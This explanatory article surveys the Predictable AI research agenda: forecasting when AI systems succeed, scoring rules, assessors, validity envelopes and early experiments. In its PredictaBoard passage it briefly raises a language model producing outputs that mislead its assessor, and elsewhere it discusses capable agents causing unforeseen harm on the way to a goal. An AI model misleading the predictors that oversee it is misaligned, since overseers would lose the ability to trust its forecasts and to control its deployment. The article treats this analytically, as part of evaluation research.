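# Predictable AI: the research agenda on anticipating when an AI system will be right and safe

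## What Predictable AI proposes and where it came from

Predictable AI is a research area that studies how to forecast whether an AI system will succeed, or act safely, on a particular task. Researchers mainly in Valencia and Cambridge launched it in 2023. They call what they forecast *validity*, a deliberately broad word for how good the outcome of using a system is on a chosen measure, such as correctness or safety. They see forecasting validity as a scientific problem in its own right, with its own data and models, and think developers should put it ahead of raw performance.

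*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the programme. It begins with a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination. An investigation may establish the cause afterwards, but Zhou and colleagues want to know whether anyone could have foreseen the failure before the robot set out. If nobody could, they argue, whoever deploys such machines is relying on luck. General-purpose models make the problem harder because they have no specification to check them against and no single task on which to maximise performance. People also use these models to get text or pictures that they could not have made themselves, so predicting the exact output is impractical and would largely remove the reason for using the model.

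### Six cars with the same average

The main illustration in the article is a set of six imaginary AI systems, A to F, each in charge of a self-driving car. All six have the same expected validity, 62.5%, so ranking them by average performance could not tell them apart. The driving conditions are described by two features, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and can be modelled quite well from that feature alone with a simple logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. Car B's failures can be modelled the same way from fog alone. Predicting the failures of C and D requires both features. The failures of E and F fit no simple function of the two features, and may have no pattern at all.

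The owner of car A can avoid mountain roads and have a decent car for everything else. Car E has the same average, but its owner can do little except accept that about three journeys in eight will go wrong.

An average also depends on the mix of cases. A foggy winter would lower car B's success rate without any change in the car. *Not a Number* (2022), the paper by Burnell and colleagues that the six cars come from, belongs to a line of work that tries to avoid this problem. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the approach as capability-oriented evaluation. The evaluator reports a property of the system, such as its ability to solve mazes, that should stay the same when the share of hard mazes goes up. Such a property is more informative than a success rate but harder to measure, because the evaluator must understand how the capability and the difficulty of each case together produce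 success or failure.

The car example supports the claim by Zhou and colleagues that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is preferable. In their abstract they go further and say that predictability should take priority over performance. The example cannot establish this, because the six cars have identical averages and nobody choosing among them has to give up any performance. It doesn't show how to weigh predictability against performance when choosing between car A and an erratic car that succeeds on 80% of journeys.

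### Forecasting success as a separate problem

Zhou and colleagues aim for *predictably* valid systems, a goal they place between two older ones. Computer scientists have traditionally hoped for *provably* correct systems, which come with a proof that they work on every input. Machine learning researchers mostly settle for *probably* correct systems, which work at some measured average rate. A predictably valid system may fail often, as long as someone can say precisely and reliably where it will fail.

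This requires solving two separate problems. The first, which the paper calls the base problem, is the task itself, in this case finding a series of actions that gets the car to its destination. The system that does this is the base system. The solution to the second, the "alt" problem, is a predictor, which takes in a description of the journey, the car and the passenger and returns a probability that the trip will end well. The predictor doesn't need to know which lane the car will choose. One kind of predictor, called an assessor, is a separate model trained on records of past journeys, each marked as valid or not. It can draw on information that the base system never uses, such as whether stronger systems failed on similar tasks. People can also act as predictors, and so can the base system itself.

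Zhou and colleagues use a car journey to argue that the second problem may be easier than the first. They compare three things one might try to forecast. The movements of other drivers and pedestrians are almost impossible to predict. The car's own steering and braking depend on those movements and may also be partly random. Whether the car arrives safely is easier to forecast, because very different drives can all end in a safe arrival and the forecaster can choose an indicator that is more predictable. Zhou and colleagues describe the irreducible uncertainty in this last case as "arguably smaller", but they do not measure it.

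One reason for doubt comes from José Hernández-Orallo, the article's last author, in Barbara Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*. He observed that a user who could perfectly predict when a chatbot is right would often have to know more than the chatbot, and would then have little use for it. He takes this as a reason to build assessors instead of leaving the job to users. But the same worry applies to an assessor, which has to find regularities in a system's successes without being able to do the task. Whether it can do so has to be tested, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

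### How to score a forecast

Forecasts in this field are usually probabilities, such as a 0.9 chance that a journey will end safely. The outcome of a single journey cannot show whether such a forecast was right, so researchers score many forecasts together. The most common measure in this literature is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

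Even the best possible forecaster may not get near zero. Zhou and colleagues take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Someone who knows this will forecast 0.7 on every toss. Heads then costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and tails costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and since heads comes up seven times in ten the expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Any other forecast does worse on average. Saying 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and giving heads a probability of 1 scores 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

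The 0.21 reflects *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no information could remove. A forecaster who does not know the coin's bias and says 0.5 incurs a further 0.04 from *epistemic* uncertainty, which better information or a better model would remove.

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a base-rate forecast, which gives every case the system's average success rate. For each of the six cars, that forecast is always 0.625, which scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, if every journey counts as either a success or a failure. For a system that succeeds nine times in ten, the base-rate forecast scores 0.09, so a predictor that scored 0.10 would look good but do worse than this baseline.

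Two further measures separate calibration from ranking, which the Brier score combines. *Calibration* is the agreement between forecasts and frequencies, so about 80% of the journeys given a 0.8 chance should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping similar forecasts, taking the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

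A hypothetical car shows how the measures can differ. It makes half its journeys on straight roads, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half on winding roads, where it succeeds 35% of the time. Its average success rate is again 62.5%.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 for every journey | 0.234 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on straight roads, 0.35 on winding roads | 0.159 | 0 | 0.79 |
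| 1 on straight roads, 0 on winding roads | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.79 |

The base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated but gives the passenger no information specific to today's trip. Although the all-or-nothing forecast ranks journeys just as well as the careful one, its probabilities would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value. A reject rule withholds a case from the system when the forecast chance of success falls below a threshold, so it needs probabilities that match how often the system succeeds.

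Suppose that on winding roads car E always fails in fog and always succeeds in clear weather. A predictor that used the weather as well as the road would lower the score from 0.159 to 0.045. Most of the uncertainty that looked like chance from the road alone was therefore epistemic. Calling car E unpredictable requires specifying which features and what kind of model the prediction uses.

A very reliable system is also easy to forecast. If a car succeeds on 99.9% of journeys, someone who always predicts success with probability 0.999 gets a Brier score of about 0.001 but gives passengers no warning of the journeys that fail. So a low Brier score does not by itself show that anyone can foresee the failures.

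### Five reasons for wanting forecasts

Zhou and colleagues call predictability an essential precondition for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety, and they argue for each using the example of a self-driving car. The most direct argument, for safety, is that an operator should run the car only in conditions where the risk of harm is predictably low, and should reject routes where the estimated risk is high or the estimate is unreliable. The operator cannot do this without a way to estimate the probability of harm.

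Human control also depends on predictability. Regulators and manufacturers often rely on a person at the wheel to take over when conditions get difficult. If that person cannot anticipate those conditions early enough, the authors argue, relying on a human can make things worse, because everyone else believes someone is in control.

They write that to trust a car, passengers need to be able to judge from the weather and the route whether it will cope, but do not need to understand its software. Hernández-Orallo defines trust similarly, as knowing where to expect a valid result and where to expect an invalid one. He would rather people trusted a system too little than too much. His example was early ChatGPT, which could put the proof of a conjecture into verse and then fail to add five numbers. This upset the expectations people had formed from calculators and from each other. He told Steffen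 that users cannot be left to sort this out alone, and proposed an external model that would warn them when the system was about to fail.

Liability depends on foreseeability. If a car crashes on a foggy trip through the mountains, a court may ask whether a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk. Under the standard Zhou and colleagues have in mind, a harm is foreseeable if "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it, whether or not the car or its designers did. Manufacturers may not like this standard, because each improvement in assessors makes more accidents foreseeable and so expands what a careful operator ought to have known.

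The alignment argument seems the weakest of the five. In its example, a passenger gets into a self-driving car after a heavy dinner and asks for the shortest way home. The car takes a gentle detour because winding roads have made this passenger sick before. Whether that was a good outcome depends on the person, so a predictor has to consider the user and the context as well as the route. That point is sound, but it doesn't show that forecasting makes a system any better at serving what people want. It shows only that one might learn in advance when the system will fail to do so.

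"Precondition" is also too strong for systems that hardly ever fail. People use lifts without forecasting each ride because lifts almost never go wrong. The case for forecasting is much stronger where failures are common or unevenly spread, as in many uses of general-purpose AI.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Researchers in several established fields also try to build AI systems that people can rely on. The comparisons below follow the account of Zhou and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that their field is distinct.

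Researchers in explainable AI try to find out what led a system to a particular decision, usually afterward. A forecast is made before the decision and may not require running the system at all. Hernández-Orallo adds that predictions are usually easier to check than explanations. The outcome shows whether a forecast was right, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning even when that account is false. Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism inside the system that turns inputs into outputs. Prediction doesn't require finding that mechanism, though Zhou and colleagues hope to use findings from interpretability research.

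Uncertainty estimation is much closer to Predictable AI. Many machine learning models attach a probability to their own answers, and a large literature studies how good those probabilities are. Proponents of Predictable AI note that these estimates generally concern only success and usually depend on one particular technique. A separate predictor can forecast fairness or energy use as well as correctness. It can do so before the system runs, even if the system is a planning algorithm that uses no probabilities. But the proponents also count a system's estimate of its own success as a legitimate way to forecast validity, so Predictable AI looks here more like an extension of an existing subject than a departure from it.

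Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it serves its intended purpose. Zhou and colleagues think full verification is no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, and instead offer probabilistic estimates of where a system works. These estimates give weaker assurance than verification and validation, and some of them will be wrong.

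The Predictable AI paper draws a similar contrast with Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees using an explicit model of the world. By the paper's account, that programme needs a model of how the system turns inputs into outputs, another of how those outputs affect the world, and a third of how good the resulting state is. A predictor instead estimates validity directly from the input. This avoids modelling the behaviour of the system and its surroundings, which the paper describes as the hardest things to forecast. The drawback is that an assessor learns from past test results, and when conditions change, patterns in those results give less reason for confidence than a correct model of the world would.

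### From a launch event to a journal article

The initiative began with a one-day meeting on 8 March 2023. AEPIA's *Predictable AI*, an announcement by the Spanish association for artificial intelligence, lists two research centres from Cambridge and two from Valencia among the organisers. It gives the initiative two aims. One was to rethink the evaluation of present systems as a problem of inference, using test results to anticipate behaviour under new conditions. The other was to find robust patterns in the development of AI as a whole, such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. According to CSER's *Predictable AI*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the morning session was on "Predictable AI Systems" and the afternoon session on "Predictable AI Futures". The speakers came from universities, DeepMind, Microsoft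 Research and the European Commission's research centre.

The group submitted its paper to the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on 2 October 2023 and released a preprint a week later. In the abstract of that first version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023) wrote of anticipating "key indicators" of AI ecosystems and promised to clarify the questions and hypotheses of a new field. They already listed the same five motivations and wanted predictability to come before performance. They did not mention validity or promise a formal definition in the abstract.

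Revised versions of the preprint appeared in October 2024 and January 2025. By then the "key indicators" had become "key validity indicators", such as performance and safety, and the abstract listed a formal account of predictability, a survey of possible predictors and a discussion of the trade-off with validity. The revised text examined four cases: agents in a navigation contest, GPT-3 models on a data-formatting task, human judgements of difficulty, and scaling laws.

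The journal accepted the article on 26 January 2026, nearly 28 months after submission, and published it online four days later. This version has seven cases. The added cases cover how ordinary people form expectations of a chatbot, how a detailed description of a task's demands helps forecast success, and how an agent's chances of success fall as tasks get longer. The abstract now opens with the contrast between provable, probable and predictable validity. The published version also adds the comparison of the three forecasting targets and an example about routing customer complaints in which a system's validity and its predictability diverge.

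Since 2023, the balance between the two aims has shifted towards specific uses. The journal article still claims the whole range, from a single user's request to the future of the field, but it says that most of its examples concern specific uses, where it expects more immediate benefits. Five of the seven cases are about individual instances. The mathematics shifted too. The revised preprint began with a general formula for populations of systems and users changing over time, while the journal article begins with one system, one user and one instance, and leaves the general formula to an appendix.

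## How predictability is defined, and who can predict what

The definitions in the journal article start from an instance i, such as a journey, a system s that handles it, such as a car, and a user u, such as a passenger. Zhou and colleagues call a probability distribution over such triples an ecosystem, written ℰ. In this example, it describes how often each combination of journey, car and passenger occurs. Validity V is a random variable, because the same car may succeed on a road one day and fail on it the next. The probability that V takes the value v in a given case is p(v | i, s, u).

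### Expected validity and unpredictability

Expected validity is

𝕍(p, ℰ) = 𝔼 [ ∫ v · p(v | i, s, u) dv ], with ⟨i, s, u⟩ drawn from ℰ.

The integral is the average validity for one triple, and 𝔼 averages it over all triples in the proportions set by ℰ. If V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the integral is the chance of success for that triple and 𝕍 is the overall success rate, which is 62.5% for each of the six imaginary cars.

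Unpredictability is

Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼 [ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with ⟨i, s, u⟩ drawn from ℰ and v from p(V | i, s, u).

Here p̂ is a predictor that maps a triple to a forecast, and v is the actual outcome. S is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and 𝔼 is again the average over cases. F_b is the family of predictors that someone could train and run within a budget b. Q is the minimum over this family, which is the lowest expected error that any of its predictors can reach.

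For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected Brier score on a single triple splits into two parts:

(p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is aleatoric uncertainty (0.21 for the biased coin) and is the same for every predictor. Families of predictors differ only in how close their forecast p̂ can get to the true chance p.

Zhou and colleagues write that Q refers to a family of predictors because predictability depends on how powerful the predictors are. Some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more effort uncovers a pattern. The budget may limit computing power, memory, time, data or the number of parameters. In the car example, it limits how many features a logistic function may use. One feature is enough for a low Q with cars A and B, but C and D need two. For E and F, Q stays high even with two.

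Q can be calculated for a smaller, invented example. Suppose roads are straight or winding, the weather is clear or foggy, and the four combinations are equally common. One car fails on every winding road. Another fails only on winding roads in fog. A third fails only on straight roads in fog and on winding roads in clear weather.

| Family of predictors | Fails on winding roads | Fails on winding roads in fog | Fails on straight roads in fog and winding roads in clear weather |
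|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic function of one feature | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Logistic function of both features | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Table with one forecast for each combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A zero for a logistic function means that its Brier score can get arbitrarily close to zero.) The third car follows a perfectly regular pattern, but a logistic function adds up the effects of road and weather, and no such sum can represent a pattern in which fog is bad on one kind of road and good on the other. A table with a separate forecast for each combination of road and weather can represent it, but this approach needs more data as features are added. With ten yes-or-no features, the table would have 1,024 entries, and many of them might have no past journeys behind them.

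Nobody can try every member of a large family of predictors, so experiments give only an upper bound on Q. If an assessor scores 0.15 on a large enough set of new cases, Q is at most about 0.15 for any family that contains that assessor. A poor score is much weaker evidence that a system is unpredictable than a good score is that it is predictable, because a predictor in the family that nobody has tried yet might do better.

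The distribution ℰ can be narrow or broad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 answering a user called Alice, where neither remembers earlier requests. Here Q measures how hard it is to predict which of Alice's requests will get a valid response. Q could be quite different if ℰ covered all the model's users.

When earlier events matter, a history replaces the triple. The history up to time t contains the instances, systems and users at each step, a record of which ones interacted, and the past outputs and validity values. The predictor forecasts V at time t + h, where h is the prediction horizon. This version could cover a fleet of cars and estimate the chance that the next trip will go well after five successful ones. It also separates any randomness in how systems and users behave from any variation in the validity scores that people assign. If two reviewers would grade the same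 answer differently, even a predictor given the answer in advance could not forecast the grade perfectly.

### What kind of forecast

Zhou and colleagues classify forecasting problems along five axes. One is the information the predictor receives, which may include a measure of how complex or noisy the instance is. Test results usually cover only some combinations of instances and systems, so the predictor must generalise to the rest.

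Predictors also differ in timing. An anticipative predictor makes its forecast before the base system runs. A reactive predictor, such as a content filter, waits for the output o and estimates p̂(V | i, o, s, u) before anyone uses that output. Judging a finished output is easier, especially for safety, but it comes too late if the system is an agent whose actions could themselves do harm. Waiting for the output also uses compute on a run that may be useless.

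The boundary is less sharp than the two names suggest. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores language models together with their assessors. It excludes any assessor that uses the model's output, partly to save computation and because a model might produce outputs that mislead the assessor. But it allows assessors to use the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt. An assessor that uses these activations doesn't see the model's answer, but it can't make a prediction until the model has started running.

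Granularity is how much a forecast covers, which may be one request or a batch, and one system or user or many. Someone with forecasts for single instances can average them to predict a benchmark score, or look for the worst case by picking out the lowest forecasts from a large set. But they can't work backwards from an average to single instances without more information. Knowing that the average is 62.5%, for example, isn't enough to tell which journeys will fail.

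The prediction horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues use "forecasting" only for long horizons. They want to distinguish whether one output will be good for a user from whether long-term use of the system will be. The last axis, which they call hypotheticality, is whether the predictor can be applied to a system that nobody has built or tested. A predictor for such a system has to rely on what the system's developers know in advance, such as the planned amount of training data.

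The article lists ten examples, some based on published experiments and others devised to cover unexplored cases. Five of them show how far apart the targets can be:

| Example | Information available | What people want to forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trip in a self-driving car | Route, weather, traffic, state of the car | Safe arrival | One trip |
| Moderating a public language model | The prompt, safety scores of past responses to similar prompts | Whether the output will break the safety policy | Almost none |
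| Training the next large language model | Planned computing power, training data and model size | Benchmark scores of a model that does not exist yet | Long |
| Generating a marketing speech | Outline of the speech, audience demographics, restrictions | How many listeners the speech persuades to buy the product | Several months |
| Dependency on a language model | The user's sequence of requests and profile | Score on an expert-designed questionnaire | Long |

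The formulas apply equally to all five, but some provide far more outcomes than others for training and testing a predictor. A company can automatically score the safety of a great many outputs, while it trains few frontier models and so has few past results to extrapolate from. Sales depend on much besides the speech, and a study of dependency would have to follow each user for a long time. The definition allows almost any indicator to be a target, but how well anyone can predict that indicator depends heavily on how often and how easily the outcome can be observed.

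### People, the system itself or a separate model

People already forecast informally how well AI systems will perform. A user may decide against making a request because they expect the chatbot to get it wrong, which is an anticipative forecast, or may discard the answer after reading it, which is a reactive one. For broader forecasts, researchers have surveyed experts, crowdsourced predictions and extrapolated trends. Zhou and colleagues think prediction markets and structured methods for eliciting expert judgement deserve more attention. Human forecasts need no training set of past results, but Zhou and colleagues report that people are poor at spotting where language models fail.

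The system can also forecast its own success, and a well-calibrated confidence estimate can be a powerful predictor. The article raises several objections to relying on such estimates. The system has only its own training data and no information about how other systems performed. Fine-tuning on human preferences has made language models' confidence less reliable. Their probabilities usually apply to the next token (a word or part of a word) or to a single action, so they are a poor guide to whether a long task will succeed. Someone also has to run the system to get the estimate. Finally, asking one system both to do a task well and to judge its own chances creates competing objectives, and developers might gain accuracy on one at the expense of the other.

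Some of these limits come from current methods rather than from self-prediction itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained language models to estimate, without referring to a particular answer, whether they would get a question right. The estimates were satisfactory on familiar kinds of question but worse on novel tasks.

The third option is an external model. Zhou and colleagues consider this generally more versatile than self-estimation because it can forecast more than performance. The external model may be an assessor trained on test results, a moderation filter, a model that compares a task's demands with a system's capabilities, or another language model prompted to make a forecast.

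External models also have drawbacks. An assessor for a particular language model usually needs that model's marked answers to a set of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that language models are erratic in ways that limit any assessor. A small change in wording can produce a very different result, and success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones. An external model must also be accurate itself, so anyone who relies on it has a second system whose failures they need to understand. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that another predictor could forecast how reliable the assessor will be, but they leave open how much uncertainty this third level could remove.

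### Predicting outcomes when actions are unpredictable

A predictor of validity does not have to forecast everything the system does, which may be impossible for very capable systems. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals.

His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. This contradicts the definition, so the prediction must be impossible.

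The argument fails without a restriction, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic system could predict its next decision by running the copy first, without becoming any smarter. The proof is more convincing if it covers only unaided human thought. Even then, it shows only that people can't predict all of the system's decisions, which leaves room for predicting some of them. Yampolskiy himself writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

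More importantly for Predictable AI, the argument that anyone who can predict a system's decisions could also make them does not apply to outcomes. A spectator can expect the chess computer Deep Blue to beat an amateur without being able to play its moves. Yampolskiy makes this distinction too, noting that Deep Blue's developers did not know which move it would make each turn but could predict that it would try to win. He accepts that people may learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty even if they cannot predict the steps towards it. Zhou and colleagues cite his paper to support their view that forecasting a system's full behaviour is often impractical.

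Yampolskiy also draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Predictable AI does not require such a method, because a predictor can be useful if it is right often enough about one system over a limited range of cases.

He also argues, more troublingly, that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A correct forecast that an agent will reach its goal may therefore leave out the damage it does on the way. Zhou and colleagues can reply that V should include everything people care about, so a car that arrives after injuring a cyclist has not made a valid journey. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice someone has to think of the harm, find a way to measure it and collect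 examples that a predictor can learn from. The forecast could be least reliable when it matters most, because a highly capable system may cause a kind of harm that never appeared in the test results.

### The complaints router

Zhou and colleagues use a classification task to show that validity and predictability don't always go together. A language model has to send each customer complaint to one of five departments, which should receive 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the complaints. They compare four routers: one that sends everything to the fourth department, one that picks a department at random, one that is always right and one that is always wrong.

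In this example they define predictability without Q, as the probability that the best predictor in a chosen family, here all computable predictors, correctly anticipates whether the router will be right. They assume that 30% of the task is irreducibly uncertain and conclude that predictability cannot exceed 70%.

The figures do not fit this definition. The constant router is wrong on 85% of complaints, so a predictor that always predicts failure is right 85% of the time. The random router has a one-in-five chance of being right on every complaint, so the same predictor is right 80% of the time. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the article, and the last two are calculated from its assumptions.

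| Router | Success rate | Predictability in the article | Accuracy of always predicting the likelier outcome | Brier score of the base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fourth department | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Random department | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best computable predictor must do at least as well as one that always predicts "fail", so 0.70 and 0.20 are both too low. The value 0.70 would make sense as a ceiling on the accuracy of choosing the right department out of five, but forecasting whether one particular router is right is a different problem with only two possible answers. The 0.20 appears to be the random router's success rate, not the accuracy of a forecast about it. The two rows with predictability 1.00 also exceed the supposed ceiling of 0.70.

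A router that is always right and one that is always wrong are both fully predictable, so predictability alone is not a sufficient reason to choose a system. In the formal version, Q is zero in both cases for any family that includes the right constant forecast.

The authors also conclude that random behaviour can make predictability much worse. Accuracy shows little of this difference (0.85 against 0.80) and is a poor measure of it. For the random router, a forecast of 0.2 on every complaint is the best possible without seeing the router's choice, so Q is 0.16 for any family that includes this forecast. For the constant router, a predictor that could recognise complaints meant for the fourth department would score below 0.1275, and could reach 0 if the text always determined the right department. Pacchiardi and colleagues report a rescaled Brier score, due to Winkler, that gives 0 to a base-rate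 forecast and 1 to a perfect one. On that scale, no anticipative predictor can be expected to score above 0 for the random router, while one for the constant router might score as high as 1.

A reactive predictor can do better because it sees the system's output. Once the random router has picked a department, anyone who can tell where the complaint belongs can check the choice. Although nobody can anticipate the router's mistakes, they are no harder to catch than those of any other router.

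Zhou and colleagues argue later in the article that making a system simpler does not necessarily make its successes easier to foresee. The constant router supports this claim. Its behaviour is as simple as possible, yet predicting where it fails means working out which complaints belong to the fourth department. They describe this as learning the original classification problem, although it is only part of that problem, since the predictor need not tell the other four departments apart.

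### The validity envelope

Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system is predicted to be valid its validity envelope. Formally, it is the largest part ℰ′ of the ecosystem for which

𝕍(p̂, ℰ′) ≥ ω and 𝔼 [ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ] ≤ σ.

The number ω is the lowest acceptable average validity, and σ is the highest acceptable forecasting loss. An operator might set ω to 0.9, find the envelope for a delivery robot and keep the robot inside it.

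Both conditions apply to averages, so the envelope can even include journeys that are known to fail. Suppose a predictor knows with certainty which 600 of 1,000 journeys will succeed and which 400 will fail. Its loss is zero, so only the 0.9 condition matters. The 600 successful journeys have an average of 1, but the envelope is the largest set that qualifies, so it also includes 66 of the failures. The average is then 600 out of 666, which is still just over 90%.

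*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) reaches the same result for classifiers that may decline to answer. The goal is to accept as many cases as possible while keeping the average risk of the accepted cases at or below a target λ. The paper proves that the best rule accepts every case whose own risk is below a threshold γ = λ + b, where b is never negative. It rejects every case above γ and may choose at random for cases exactly at γ. Very safe cases lower the average, so the rule can accept some cases riskier than the target. In the example above, λ is 0.1 but γ is 1, and the rule would accept one in six of the certain failures.

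Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A cap on the overall error rate may be enough for a batch of data-formatting jobs that someone will check afterwards, but it doesn't help a passenger about to take one of the 66 journeys that will fail.

A threshold on each instance avoids the problem. Franc and colleagues discuss a model Chow proposed in 1970, in which every rejection carries a fixed penalty and the system accepts a case only if its expected risk is lower than that penalty, so safe cases cannot make up for dangerous ones. Elsewhere in their article, Zhou and colleagues use a similar reject rule, with a threshold τ on the predicted chance of success. With τ at 0.9, the rule would accept the 600 good journeys and none of the others. If the predictor is well calibrated, the average chance of success across the accepted cases will also be at least 0.9.

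The stricter rule, a threshold of 0.9 on each journey, requires calibrated probabilities. Franc and colleagues show that a designer can cap average risk with only a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, setting the cut-off from known results. The stricter rule also excludes a journey with an 85% chance of success, however safe the rest are.

The loss condition is also a problem because it excludes accurate forecasts of moderate risk and admits known failures. Suppose 1,000 journeys each have exactly a 90% chance of success, and a predictor correctly assigns that probability every time. Its Brier score is 0.09, so none of these journeys can be in the envelope if σ is 0.05. If instead 900 journeys were certain to succeed and 100 were certain to fail, and the predictor forecast them all correctly, the loss would be zero and the whole set would qualify.

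The formula also averages the forecasts p̂ rather than the actual outcomes. Suppose a predictor gives 750 journeys a success probability of 1, and all of them succeed, and gives another 250 a probability of 0.6, and all of them fail. The average forecast is 0.9 and the Brier score is 0.09. An envelope with ω at 0.9 and σ at 0.09 would include all 1,000 journeys, although only 75% succeed. Using true validity in the first condition would remove this gap, but an operator would have to estimate true validity from test results.

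Pacchiardi and colleagues take that approach with their "predictably valid region". They find the lowest threshold on the assessor's forecasts that keeps the language model's measured error among accepted questions within a set tolerance, such as 5% or 10%. The region is the share of questions accepted at that threshold. An overconfident assessor cannot enlarge it just by raising its forecasts. But the tolerance applies to the accepted questions as a group, so many easy questions can offset some that the model will probably get wrong. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a related "competence envelope", the operating conditions under which both a model's predictions and its explanations must meet a guarantee.

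Even a threshold on each instance can exclude only the failures that the predictor can predict. Among journeys correctly given a 0.9 chance of success, one in ten may be certain to fail because of something missing from the features, such as a worn brake. The predictor would be perfectly calibrated, yet all of those journeys would pass the threshold. How much of this risk remains depends on which features the predictor has and what it can learn from them.

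## Early tests on navigation agents and GPT-3

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed the assessor in *Training on the Test Set* (2022), the year before the Predictable AI initiative's launch meeting. They objected that evaluators collapse detailed test results into an average, and suggested training a second model, the assessor, on the individual results to estimate how a particular system would do on a new problem. The title plays on the machine learning rule against training a model on the data reserved for testing it. An assessor doesn't break this rule, because it isn't the model being tested, but it needs reserved test data of its own.

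Two studies from 2022 tested this kind of prediction on real systems. One used navigation agents that competed in 2019, and the other used GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models from 2020. These systems are too old for the studies' scores to indicate how predictable current systems are, but the studies show how researchers build a predictor and where its accuracy comes from.

### What an assessor learns from

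An assessor is trained on evaluation records, which Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) write as ⟨π, μ, r⟩ in *Reject Before You Run*. The profile π describes the system, for example its architecture, size and settings. The instance μ is the input, such as a prompt, and r is the measured result. Testing ten systems on 1,000 questions gives 10,000 records.

The trained assessor takes a profile π and an instance μ and returns a probability for each possible result r, R̂(r | π, μ). If answers are either right or wrong, it only needs to return the estimated probability that the answer is right (r = 1). The later definition of validity has much the same form, with a system s and an instance i, but it also includes a user.

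One assessor can learn from many systems at once because the profile is an input. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues suggested using assessors to find out what makes an instance hard, to choose the best system for each instance, and to provide confidence estimates for systems that lack them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor.

### Navigation agents in the Animal-AI Olympics

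In the Animal-AI Olympics, AI agents attempted tasks adapted mostly from research on animal cognition. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* describes twelve categories of task, ranging from moving to food in an empty arena to working out which object will get food out of an inaccessible area. Each agent received an image of the arena, its velocity and its current points, and could move forwards or backwards or turn left or right. Developers knew which objects might appear but did not see the tasks until the competition was over.

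In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues reanalysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, which involved reaching a reward in an open arena. They chose simple tasks because the agents did poorly on anything more complex. They labelled each task by hand with five features. The reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent should affect difficulty, while its colour and whether it was on the left or the right should not.

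The results broadly fitted these expectations. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with distance, −0.19 with the reward being behind the agent and −0.13 with the reward being small, compared with −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for side. But none of these correlations is strong, and rewards behind the agent also tended to be further away.

Burnell and colleagues then set aside a quarter of the results and compared five ways of forecasting them. Two used C5.0, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree produces a forecast through a branching series of questions about the agent and the task.

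| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 0.453 | |
| Average success rate of all the agents | 0.248 | 0.205 |
| Average success rate of the agent in question | 0.176 | 0.072 |
| C5.0, using the agent's identity and the three relevant features | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| C5.0, using the agent's identity and all the features | 0.148 | 0.006 |

The largest improvement comes from forecasting the overall success rate every time, which requires no knowledge of any particular agent or task. Always predicting success with certainty adds a full point to the score for each failure, and 45.3% of the results were failures, so the average score is 0.453. Always forecasting a 54.7% chance of success lowers it to 0.547 × 0.453, or 0.248.

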